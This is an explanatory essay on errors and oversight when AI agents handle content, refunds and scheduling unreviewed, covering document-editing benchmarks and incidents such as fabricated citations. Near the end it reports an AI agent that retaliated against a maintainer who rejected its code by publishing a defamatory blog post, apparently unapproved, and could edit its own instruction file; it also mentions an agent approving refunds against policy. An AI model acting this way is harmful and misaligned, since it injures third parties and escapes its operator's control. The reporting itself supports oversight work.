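# AI agents in content, customer support and scheduling: errors, oversight and accountability when nobody routinely reviews the output

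## Office work done by AI agents without routine review

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as an e-mail account, a refund system or a calendar. Companies and individuals now give agents a good deal of office work, including writing and editing documents, answering customers and arranging meetings. Agents often do this work without routine review, in which a person checks each output before it takes effect. An agent may send a newsletter or pay a refund before anyone has checked it, and a person may look at all of the results later, only a few of them, or none.

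Estimates of how widely organisations use AI agents differ. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those at organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents (using them beyond the pilot stage) in at least one business function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share was 22%. That is probably too high for a typical small firm, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from a far larger Census Bureau survey that only about 18% of US businesses used AI of any kind in April 2026. McKinsey's figure also covers every business function, with IT, knowledge management and software engineering among the most frequent, so the share using agents for letters, refunds and calendars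 is presumably lower still.

### One refund, step by step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as a system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. It also quotes the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is important to understand because that is where mistakes enter.

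A hypothetical British travel firm with five staff sells boat trips and walking holidays. Its agent writes the weekly newsletter, answers refund questions and books calls between customers and the firm's advisers. On a Tuesday night, a customer writes that she can't make Saturday's boat trip and asks for her £180 back.

The customer's e-mail starts a run. A program around the model gives it the firm's standing instructions and her message. The model can only produce text, so to look up her booking it produces a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the booking search and her name. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input: boat trip, Saturday, £180, card payment. The model then calls a search for the refund terms, which returns two pages. Under this year's terms, a customer who cancels four days ahead gets half her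 money back. The model instead follows last year's terms, which nobody deleted and which allowed a full refund. It calls the refund tool for £180, and the payment system returns a confirmation. Two more calls send the customer a friendly e-mail and put a note in her file, and the run ends.

That makes five tool calls. Longer jobs take more. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well language models edit working documents and counted 8 to 12 calls per task in a basic agent set-up.

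The firm is now £90 short, and every step looks fine. The payment system confirmed that £180 had moved, but it could not check whether the firm owed that much. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning and looks like correct work. The mistake may also spread. Next week the agent looks up earlier cases, finds the note in the customer's file and gives somebody else a full refund because of it. The week after that, the newsletter advertises free cancellation. This is error propagation, in which one mistake passes into later steps, documents or decisions. It makes the original mistake harder to find, because by then several records are consistent with it.

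The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work, here the travel firm. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. When the agent handles the refund, the principal is also the firm, although the agent writes to the customer and sounds as if it were on her side. When the agent books a call, the principal is the adviser whose diary it fills.

Output criteria are the stated conditions an output must meet to be acceptable. For a refund, they might require that the amount follow the terms in force on the day of booking, that the money go back to the original card, and that the e-mail explain the sum. If the firm has told its agent only to be polite and solve the problem, a £180 refund with a friendly note passes, whether or not that is the right amount. Consumer law sets some criteria even if the firm doesn't write them down. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying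 with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the British consumer-protection regulator, asks firms that deploy agents to make sure refund decisions follow both the customer's statutory rights and the firm's own contract terms. Prices in marketing material must include all unavoidable charges.

### Newsletter, refund, appointment

The travel firm's newsletter goes to thousands of people, most of whom will never write back. If it contains an invented attraction, the first to find out are the readers who go there. Something similar happened at a real company, Tasmania Tours, whose website recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" in a village that has a cold river but no hot springs. The post went up in July 2025 (Saueurs, 2026, *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*). The owner of the local hotel began getting puzzled calls in September,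 and before long she had about five a day, with two or three people turning up at the door (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). One party of 24 drivers made a detour for the springs. The company has since deleted the post, but a sender can't delete a newsletter that has already been e-mailed. Neither report establishes that the company's AI was an agent rather than a plain text generator, but the effect on the tourists would have been the same.

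A refund answer is a decision about money and also a statement that a customer may rely on. It affects one customer and the firm's account, and how soon anyone notices a mistake depends on its direction. Customers who get too little complain, often the same day, but those who get too much have no reason to write, so the firm finds out when it reconciles its accounts, if at all. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports an example from Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, of a customer-service agent that approved refunds against its company's policy. This is an anecdote about an unnamed firm, but such an error doesn't require unusual circumstances. The travel firm could ask for its £90 back, though it would lose some goodwill. A wrong promise is harder to withdraw. In 2024 a tribunal made Air Canada pay for what its website chatbot had told a passenger.

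Scheduling seems the most harmless of these tasks because someone will notice a wrong time or place, at the latest when the other person fails to appear, and until then a single message can fix it. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated groups of agent actions from 1 to 10, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Those ratings seem fair for a single reminder. But if everyone accepts a slot that suits the adviser badly, nothing happens later to reveal the problem.

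In the same study's sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible; the study's example is an e-mail to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. In the refund run above, two of the five calls (the payment and the e-mail) were hard or impossible to take back. The average over all agents is therefore a poor guide to how often irreversible actions occur at a firm whose runs mostly end in a message to somebody outside.

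Software is easier to check and correct. A programmer can test new code within minutes, before customers use it, and can restore the previous version if the new one is broken. A letter or a promise cannot be tested this way, and restoring an earlier version of a letter does not help once the recipient has read it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents, describes coding as a rare case with quick automatic checks. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learned of errors only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. When Laban and colleagues tested 19 models in spring 2026, Python code was the only one of 52 kinds of document that most of the models could edit repeatedly without appreciable damage.

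### Four ways to arrange the checking

A deployer can put people in four different places.

1. Approval of every output: a person reads each draft, and it takes effect only when that person releases it. This is routine review.
2. Escalation of exceptions: the agent settles ordinary cases alone and hands the rest to a person, for instance every refund above £200 or every message that mentions an injury.
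3. Sampled review: a person checks a selection of outputs, usually after they have taken effect.
4. No review: a person looks only when somebody complains.

A firm can choose a different one of these for each task. The travel firm could spend twenty minutes a week approving the newsletter, have large refunds escalated to a person, check a sample of the small ones and leave appointments unreviewed. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also combine methods. Agents that deal with outsiders often need a person's approval at critical steps. Some teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to score its confidence in each answer. Experts then review the low-scoring answers and a random selection of the high-scoring ones.

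Escalation catches only the cases its conditions describe. The mistaken £180 refund is below the £200 limit, and nothing in the run indicated doubt, so the case never reaches a person. Sampling might find it, but only after the money has gone, and a small sample can miss a rare mistake for a long time. Approval of every output can fail in practice if outputs can be published without it, as happened at Tasmania Tours. The owner normally reviewed each post, but a third party produced the company's marketing with AI, and some posts went live "by mistake" while he was out of the country. If the publishing tool had required his approval, the hot springs post would have waited until he returned, and he might have caught the mistake.

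Two figures suggest that people are still involved in most agents' work, though I would not take much comfort from either for office work. Pan and colleagues also surveyed the builders of 86 agents in pilot or regular use between July and October 2025, and 68% of those who answered the question said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way.

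The refund run finished in five steps, so a ten-step limit would not have stopped it. Anthropic treats its percentage as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Why firms stop checking, and what they lose

The main reason for skipping routine review is the labour it takes. Suppose the travel firm gets 120 messages a day, and a member of staff needs five minutes to answer one and three to check the agent's answer properly, which means opening the booking and the terms. Answering by hand takes ten hours a day. Checking every answer from the agent takes six, so the firm saves only four of the ten hours it hoped to save. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason for building an agent and 72% gave fewer hours of human work, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. A deployer with those aims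 will consider cutting the time spent on checking.

The volume of output also discourages review. The owner of Tasmania Tours explained that a small company competing with "the big boys" has to keep its content fresh, and each extra post is one more to read. Some deployers could not check the output even if they had time. For example, a firm that has its agent write to German customers because nobody on staff knows German cannot correct what the agent writes.

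Speed is often a weak reason to skip review. Two-thirds of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues asked about could take minutes or longer to respond, and a weekly newsletter can wait for someone to check it. Review does delay some urgent work, such as the reply to a customer who writes at night and wants an answer before morning.

People who stop approving each of an AI agent's actions may still keep control of it if they monitor its work. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving to monitoring, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.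 This is plausible for programmers, but it applies poorly to the travel firm's refund, because nobody at the firm is monitoring the agent at ten at night. The Competition and Markets Authority asks for a person who is "actively checking" and for regular review of the agent's exchanges with customers. Its worked examples do not require approval of each message, so a firm that reviews a sample seems to meet the guidance, while one that reviews nothing does not.

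Without routine review, the firm loses the chance to correct mistakes when they are easiest to fix. Before the refund tool runs, a reviewer can change £180 to £90 with a few keystrokes. The firm also loses a way to learn how its agent fails. Somebody who reads forty refund answers in a morning will notice that several of them rely on last year's terms, and will delete the old page and prevent the next hundred errors.

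When nobody routinely reviews the agent's output, the firm depends on complaints to find errors. Complaints are a skewed sample because they come from customers who lost something and took the trouble to write. If the agent becomes too generous, complaints fall and the service appears to have improved, because the firm has no other measure of it.

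## Documents that an agent edits many times

Customers can only complain about mistakes that reach them, and much of an agent's work stays inside the firm for months. The travel firm's agent might update the same price list every week, adding a trip, converting the prices for a foreign partner or regrouping the holidays by season. It starts each update from the file it saved the week before, so if it drops a trip in March, every later version will lack that trip too. Customers won't report the omission because they never saw the trip.

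DELEGATE-52, a test that Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026, simulates this kind of work. It covers 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers and recipes to crystallography files and Python code, in 310 work environments. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (equivalent to roughly 1,500 to 3,750 English words), usually five to ten editing tasks, and some files on related topics that the tasks don't require.

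### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Testing edits on this scale is hard because someone has to know the correct result of each one. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one environment, they ask the model to split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category. Then, in a fresh session with no memory of the first, they ask it to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. If both edits were perfect, the result would match the original ledger, so the researchers only have to compare the two.

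Suppose the model splits the ledger into category files but does not put one payment in any of them. The session that merges the files has no record of that payment, so the merged ledger is one entry short but still looks correct.

An edit and its inverse make one round trip, which counts as two interactions. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1 (the scores below are percentages). Each round trip starts from whatever the previous one left. The main experiment chains ten of them, 20 interactions in all, and mixes the edits, so that after the split and merge the model might convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back.

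The score's reliability depends on the measure of similarity. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each kind of document, because general-purpose measures, including an LLM judge, missed too many errors. The program for recipes weights the ingredients at 40%, the steps at 40% and the tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, while changing it to 0.2 kg does not. Because the weights are a matter of judgment, a score of 71.5 doesn't mean that 28.5% of the sentences are wrong.

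A model could also score well by doing nothing, since an untouched document matches the original. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% they did only part of it, which probably makes the scores slightly too high, because a partial edit is easier to undo than a complete one. The method can also test only edits that have an exact inverse. This matters for office work because it excludes tasks such as rewriting a letter in a warmer tone.

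### What remained after 20 interactions

The table below gives the scores for the three strongest models and the much older GPT 4o. The last column gives the share of runs in which the document lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
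| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and all 19 models lost an average of half. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a kind of document if it still scores 98 or more after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds. Python was the only kind that most models were ready for, with 17 of the 19 passing.

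In a closer look at one model, GPT 5.2, files with a rigid, repetitive structure survived better than ordinary prose with a varied vocabulary. An agent maintaining a staff handbook would therefore probably do more damage than one maintaining a highly structured file. Edits that combined several operations also did more harm. The average score after a single round trip fell from 94.0 for edits with one operation, such as sorting, to 82.6 for edits with five.

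The models have improved quickly. The final score in the test rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which dates from March 2026. A firm that tried this sort of work with GPT 4o and gave up would have been right at the time, but it can infer little from that experience about a current model.

### Longer documents, stray files and tools

The researchers tested the effect of length by having GPT 5.4 make the same edits to documents of different sizes in five of the 52 domains. After 20 interactions, a document of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 and one of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after the first round trip and 3.6 points after the tenth. Ten thousand tokens is perhaps fifteen pages, which is not long for terms and conditions with a price list attached.

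Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after the first round trip, but by 6.3 points at the end, from 71.5 to 77.8. The researchers had checked that these files didn't conflict with any of the tasks, whereas the travel firm's leftover refund terms contradicted its current ones. Clearing out old files would presumably help such a firm more than these figures suggest.

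In the main experiment the models had no tools. They received the documents as text and wrote out the changed versions in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with basic functions for reading, writing and deleting files, running Python programs, and declaring the job finished. All four did worse with these tools, even though an agent with tools could change one line and leave the rest of the file alone. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4.

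The way the models used the tools explains part of this. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits, but for 49% it wrote out the whole file itself, which exposed every line to error just as before. GPT 4.1 did this for three-quarters of its edits. The models also had to read two to five times as much text, because each tool call adds its result to the model's input. Tools did let them leave irrelevant files unopened, which they mostly did, but this didn't make up the difference. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, and later tests with better tools had different results.

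### A few large breaks

Individual documents come through several round trips almost intact and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip, even though the average scores fall in a smooth curve. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure. These failures account for about 80% of GPT 5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's. Stronger models have fewer critical failures and have them later.

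This is a problem for anyone who wants to check only occasionally. A reviewer who finds no errors in the price list after the third edit has learned very little about whether the fourth will introduce some.

The kind of damage has also changed. With weak models such as GPT 4o, 70% or more of the loss came from missing content, and a person may notice that a file has shrunk. With the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content explained only 22 to 27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the entries before and after an edit would therefore miss most of the Claude models' damage, although it would have caught most of GPT 4o's.

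Losses slow down over repeated round trips, so compounding the first loss overestimates the total. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of its score in the first round trip, 3.2% in the fifth and less than 1% in the tenth. If it had kept 94.3% of the remaining intact content every time, as it did in the first round trip, about 56% of the document would have been left after ten (0.943 to the tenth power). In fact 71.5% remained. The same calculation predicts 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ended at 80.9%, and 55% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which ended at 73.1%.

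Each session started with no memory of the others, so the model can't have learned from its mistakes. Two other explanations are more likely than that the model got more careful or repaired earlier damage.

One is repetition. Most environments have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones, and an edit does less harm the second time. In a direct test on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1 after repeating one edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 66.9 after cycling through different edits.

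The other reason is that some documents are harder than others, which makes the average score after many round trips higher than compounding the average loss would suggest. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% of what remained in every round trip, the average after one round trip would be 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's figure. After ten, the easy half would still be at 100% and the hard half at about 30%. The average would be 65%, nine points above the simple prediction, even though the rate of loss had not slowed for any single document.

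The counts of critical failures fit both explanations. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure during the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If every round trip carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55.2% did. The published averages don't show how much of the gap comes from repetition and how much from the mixture of documents.

The difference between 56% and 71.5% shows that a constant rate of loss is a poor model of this experiment. It doesn't show that the tenth edit of a real price list is safer than the first, because in an office the tenth edit may well be unlike the earlier ones. In a longer run with the same edits repeating, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100 and was still falling. At a constant 94.3% per round trip, only about 5% would have been left by then. These percentages measure how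 much content survives, whereas pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task.

A short trial is therefore a bad guide to long use, even if its score is compounded over later round trips. GPT 5 scored 91.5 after the first round trip and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1. Compounding those scores gives similar predictions, 41% for GPT 5 and 39% for Kimi K2.5, but GPT 5 finished at 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1.

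### A stress test and ordinary use

The paper drew enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking between steps. The test doesn't measure task completion or user satisfaction. Strong models lost roughly 19 to 34% over the 20 interactions, while the loss for Python was under 1% on average. The note adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and tools made for a particular kind of document.

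Much of this is fair. Few people would have an agent split and merge a ledger, convert its currency, reformat it and undo all of this without opening the file. But the note gives no figures for how much the production systems reduce the loss, and Microsoft sells such systems. The travel firm's handling of its price list also reasonably fits the description "little human checking between the steps". For such a deployer, the test is closer to ordinary use than the term "stress test" suggests, although twenty edits might take several months.

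Another limitation for offices is that the experiment uses only plain-text documents. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files contain a good deal of structure that the reader never sees on the page, and an agent can damage that structure while every visible word and number stays correct.

### Formulas, styles and hidden structure

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The tasks come in four levels, from a single edit to jobs that draw on several documents. After each run, a program checks whether the finished file contains the requested change, whether formulas and headings still work as formulas and headings, and whether the parts that should have stayed the same are unchanged. A human examiner reviewed 128 of these verdicts and agreed with 122.

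The best combination was GPT-5.5 working through Codex, OpenAI's agent program, with written instructions for each file type. It passed 67.1% of the tasks. Across all its setups, including some poor ones, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 72.5% of the single edits and 23.7% of the jobs across several documents.

Excel had the highest average pass rate of the four formats for single edits, but the lowest for long jobs on one file, at 5.8% compared with 23.3% for PDF. These averages cover all the models, many of them small. Jiang and colleagues think spreadsheets did worse on long jobs because their parts depend on each other. One wrong cell in a workbook can change results on several other sheets, whereas the pages of a PDF are fairly independent.

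The paper sorts the failures into three kinds. In the most frequent, the agent accepts a result that looks right without checking that it works, such as a spreadsheet with plausible numbers in cells that should contain formulas. In another, the agent completes each local edit but loses track of the whole document, and leaves an old page in a PDF or puts a workbook's sheets in the wrong order. In the third, it makes the edit by breaking the underlying structure, for instance by patching a PowerPoint table so that it looks updated when the table object is not.

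*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a clear case of a silent error, in which an agent replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed number. The number was correct, and a person who checked it against the source data that day would have approved it. But the cell no longer updates when the data change, so the number becomes wrong only later, perhaps when somebody updates the costs in spring and the price on the summary sheet stays the same. By then nobody will connect the error with an edit made the previous autumn.

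Changes to styles usually do less harm. If an agent makes a line bold and large instead of marking it as a heading, the page looks fine, but Word cannot include the line in the table of contents. This is a nuisance in a five-page letter, but it becomes a real problem in a 90-page contract that people navigate by its headings.

Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent's performance depends heavily on the tools it has, which qualifies the earlier result that tools made things worse. GPT-5.4, which Laban and colleagues also tested, passed 11.9% of the tasks with a fixed menu of document functions, 45.2% with a command line, and 63.8% in Codex, where it could write and run its own programs. The two findings are compatible because a model can write out a whole plain-text ledger without tools, but it can't write out an Excel file that way. A deployer who gives an agent weak tools for Office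 files can waste most of a strong model's ability. Extra written instructions don't always help, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with them (51.9%) than without (55.2%).

### Newer models

Laban and colleagues tested the models of early 2026, and DELEGATE-52 scores for their successors don't seem to be public, but there are newer results on single requests. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agent systems 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. Claude Code with the model Opus 5 passed 87.1%, while three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%. On the 96 tasks that combined several edits in one document, Claude Code passed 84.4% and the people averaged 69.4%. The choice of system still makes a big difference, as GPT-5.6 in Codex passed 66.7% overall.

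Opus 5 failed 83 tasks, and in 59 of these it delivered a file that Word opened normally but that contained an error. Such silent errors occurred in roughly one of every eleven tasks overall. Most were wrong settings or faulty structure, such as footnotes numbered in the wrong style. Park and colleagues found that only about five of the 59 involved a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had asked for. This is encouraging, because unrequested changes accumulate over a long chain of edits. If Opus 5 makes as few of them on the twentieth edit, it should lose far less than the spring models did. *WordEval* can't show whether it does, because each task starts from a clean, artificial document.

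Wu and Wu's results from September 2026 are less encouraging. They tested three commercial agents, including Codex with a model labelled gpt-6-sol, on 170 tasks with Office files. The 50 hardest tasks each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a Word document. The agents delivered valid files in 92 to 100% of these 50 tasks, but no set of files met all the conditions of its task.

The zero overstates the problem because a single failed condition fails the whole task. Wu and Wu also have not calibrated their checker against human judgement, and they report that in another group of tasks it rejected an exact figure because the reference answer was rounded. Their inspection of individual files is more convincing. In 50 easy tasks Codex made every requested change correctly, but in eight spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible. Whether that matters depends on the sheet, and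 it would matter a lot if the travel firm sent a customer a workbook with its suppliers' prices on a hidden sheet.

Agents also fail by changing too little. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, a new rule counted flights as late from 15 minutes, and the agent updated the rule but left a flight with a 15-minute delay listed as on time in the summary. In another, the agent changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice had to be in order. *EditPropBench* (2026) measures the first problem in scientific manuscripts by testing how many dependent statements a model also corrects when one fact changes. On the hard cases, where the dependent statement doesn't repeat the fact explicitly, the strongest system missed roughly 30%. A round trip would catch little of this, because a model that doesn't update a summary when making an edit has nothing to undo there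 when reversing it.

### Limiting what an edit can touch

Better tool design can prevent some of this damage. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes an editing tool for scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Usually, a model rewrites a whole section for every revision. With *PatchWrite*, the model proposes a change to a limited range of lines, and the program locks the numbers and citations. The program then tries to typeset the paper. If this fails, or if a locked item has changed, it keeps the last good version, so the rejected edit doesn't become the starting point for the next one. This protection is weaker when the model proposes an invalid or overlong edit, because the tool then goes back to rewriting the whole section. The typesetting check also doesn't detect false statements.

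The travel firm has no typesetting check for its price list, but it could let the agent change only the rows for the trip in question and have a program reject any edit that alters another row. It could also keep a master copy that the agent can read but not overwrite, and produce the partner's version and the seasonal version from the master each time instead of from last week's output. An error in the partner's version would then not carry over into other versions. The master would still need changes when a price goes up, and a person could approve those few lines in a couple of minutes.

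## Articles and reports published without a check

A master copy only helps until an article or report is published. After that, other people reprint it, quote it and act on it, usually assuming that somebody has checked it. In 2025 a newspaper supplement recommended books that don't exist, and a consultancy sold the Australian government a report with invented references. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and a news site then misquoted him when reporting the attack.

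Only the attack itself seems to have been done by an agent acting alone. In the other cases, people used a language model to help with a text and then passed on material they hadn't checked. They could have read it first, whereas the agent's operator says he saw the attack only after it was online.

### Ten books that nobody wrote

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index", which included a summer reading list of fifteen books. Ten of the titles were fake, according to Mariotti's *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake, AI-Created Book List?* One of them was "The Last Algorithm", supposedly a thriller by Andy Weir about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious. Weir is a real novelist and the plot sounds like one of his, which is presumably why the entry didn't look odd.

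Defector reports that Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, put the list together with ChatGPT. The Sun-Times first said that a freelancer had used "an AI agent", in a statement reprinted in *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025). But by his own account, Buscaglia was using a chatbot himself. He told the technology news site 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the material first, but had not done so this time.

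Buscaglia was writing for King Features, a Hearst unit that sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content and said Buscaglia hadn't disclosed that he used it. By his account in The Atlantic's *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, he submitted a first draft and the company apparently distributed it without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing it. The policy did not remove the need for an editor, who could have found the problem by looking up the titles, even without suspecting AI.

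Nobody at the Chicago Sun-Times reviewed the pages either. Its circulation department had bought the supplement to save money, and Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, had quickly approved the deal. A spokesman said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this". The Philadelphia Inquirer had already run the same supplement on 15 May. Its newsroom had no part in it either, and the paper had been buying material from King Features for more than 40 years.

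It was reasonable for the Sun-Times to trust King Features, where an editor can check a list once for every newspaper that buys it. It would be wasteful for each buyer to repeat the whole job. The Sun-Times had also just cut its editorial staff by 20%, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). But the arrangement only works if somebody at the source checks the list, and the newspaper assumed this without finding out. Looking up just two titles would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. Ten of the fifteen were fake, so two chosen at random had about a 90% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 5/15 × 4/14).

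Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* gives a timeline of the error's discovery. A book blogger known as Tina TBR found it and posted a photo of the list on Monday evening. One of her followers copied the photo to another network at 6:04 the next morning. At 8:44 an executive e-mailed Bell, who thought the photo was "an AI-generated joke". 404 Media had published the story by 10:46.

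Both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions, but the printed copies of the Sun-Times, which had a paid Sunday circulation of 51,000, could not be recalled. The Sun-Times promised not to charge subscribers for the supplement, and King Features fired Buscaglia. At Chicago Public Media, a standards team and newsroom editors now review licensed material.

Pages other than the book list also had errors. An article on hammocks quoted a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, but 404 Media could find no trace of the professor. Nine days after the first reports, Sun-Times staff described further errors. Bell's long apology also needed a correction because she had listed the wrong comics as ones the paper buys from King Features.

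### References as a sign of care

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the rules and IT system it uses to penalise jobseekers automatically (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). The department published the 237-page report, which cost 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000), on its website in July 2025.

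Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read in the report that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of. Its title was outside her field. Newsday (2025) reports that he went on to find up to 20 errors, including references to works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

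Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used Azure OpenAI, a language-model service, but didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors. AI very likely did produce them, since language models are known to invent references. There is no sign that an agent worked alone. Deloitte's staff delivered the report and the department published it, so at least two organisations could have checked the references.

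The reasons neither caught the errors are not public, but the references may have made checking seem unnecessary, because most readers assume that an author has read the sources in the footnotes. Rudge said that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" and that its authors had cited the work without reading it. A spot check would also have been less reliable here than for the book list. If the 20 errors were on 20 different pages, a person who checked everything on ten random pages would have had about a 59% chance of finding at least one.

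The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Deloitte's corrected version, dated 26 September, did not appear on the department's website until Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of the country, with more than a dozen false references and footnotes deleted (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Anyone who had relied on the July version in the meantime had to notice the change for themselves. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

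Deloitte and the department both said the report's substance was unaffected. That may well be true of findings that came from examining the department's IT system. But if removing a dozen sources changed no conclusion, those sources weren't supporting any. The quotation from the judge is harder to dismiss than the missing books. Rudge pointed out that the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, and a false quotation from a judgment misstates that law to the people who have to follow it.

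In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

### An attack that no person read first

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, chart-drawing software with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and refused the change because the project requires a human contributor who understands the code, and because he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him (Willison, 2026).

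The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes passages that accuse him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had looked up his contribution record and personal information, and mixed what it found with invented details and guesses about his motives.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh published the operator's explanation. The operator had told the agent to find and fix errors in scientific software, schedule its own work, and write a public blog about what it was doing. The blog was partly for supervision, since the operator could read it "rather then getting messages". The public could therefore read the agent's posts at least as early as the one person responsible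 for them.

When the agent escalated comments on its work to the operator, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it in advance. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional".

The agent's instruction file called it a "scientific programming God!" and told it not to "stand down" if it was right, but didn't tell it to attack anyone. Shambaugh thinks the two quoted lines help explain the post, and is struck by how tame the rest of the file is. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines were added.

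Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and writing were also too fast for a person. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His estimate seems reasonable, but the pattern of activity is better evidence that a program was running the account than that nobody sent it an instruction during those 59 hours. The operator's denial is impossible to verify. 404 Media, which reported on the case before the operator came forward, thought there was no way of knowing whether the agent had acted alone.

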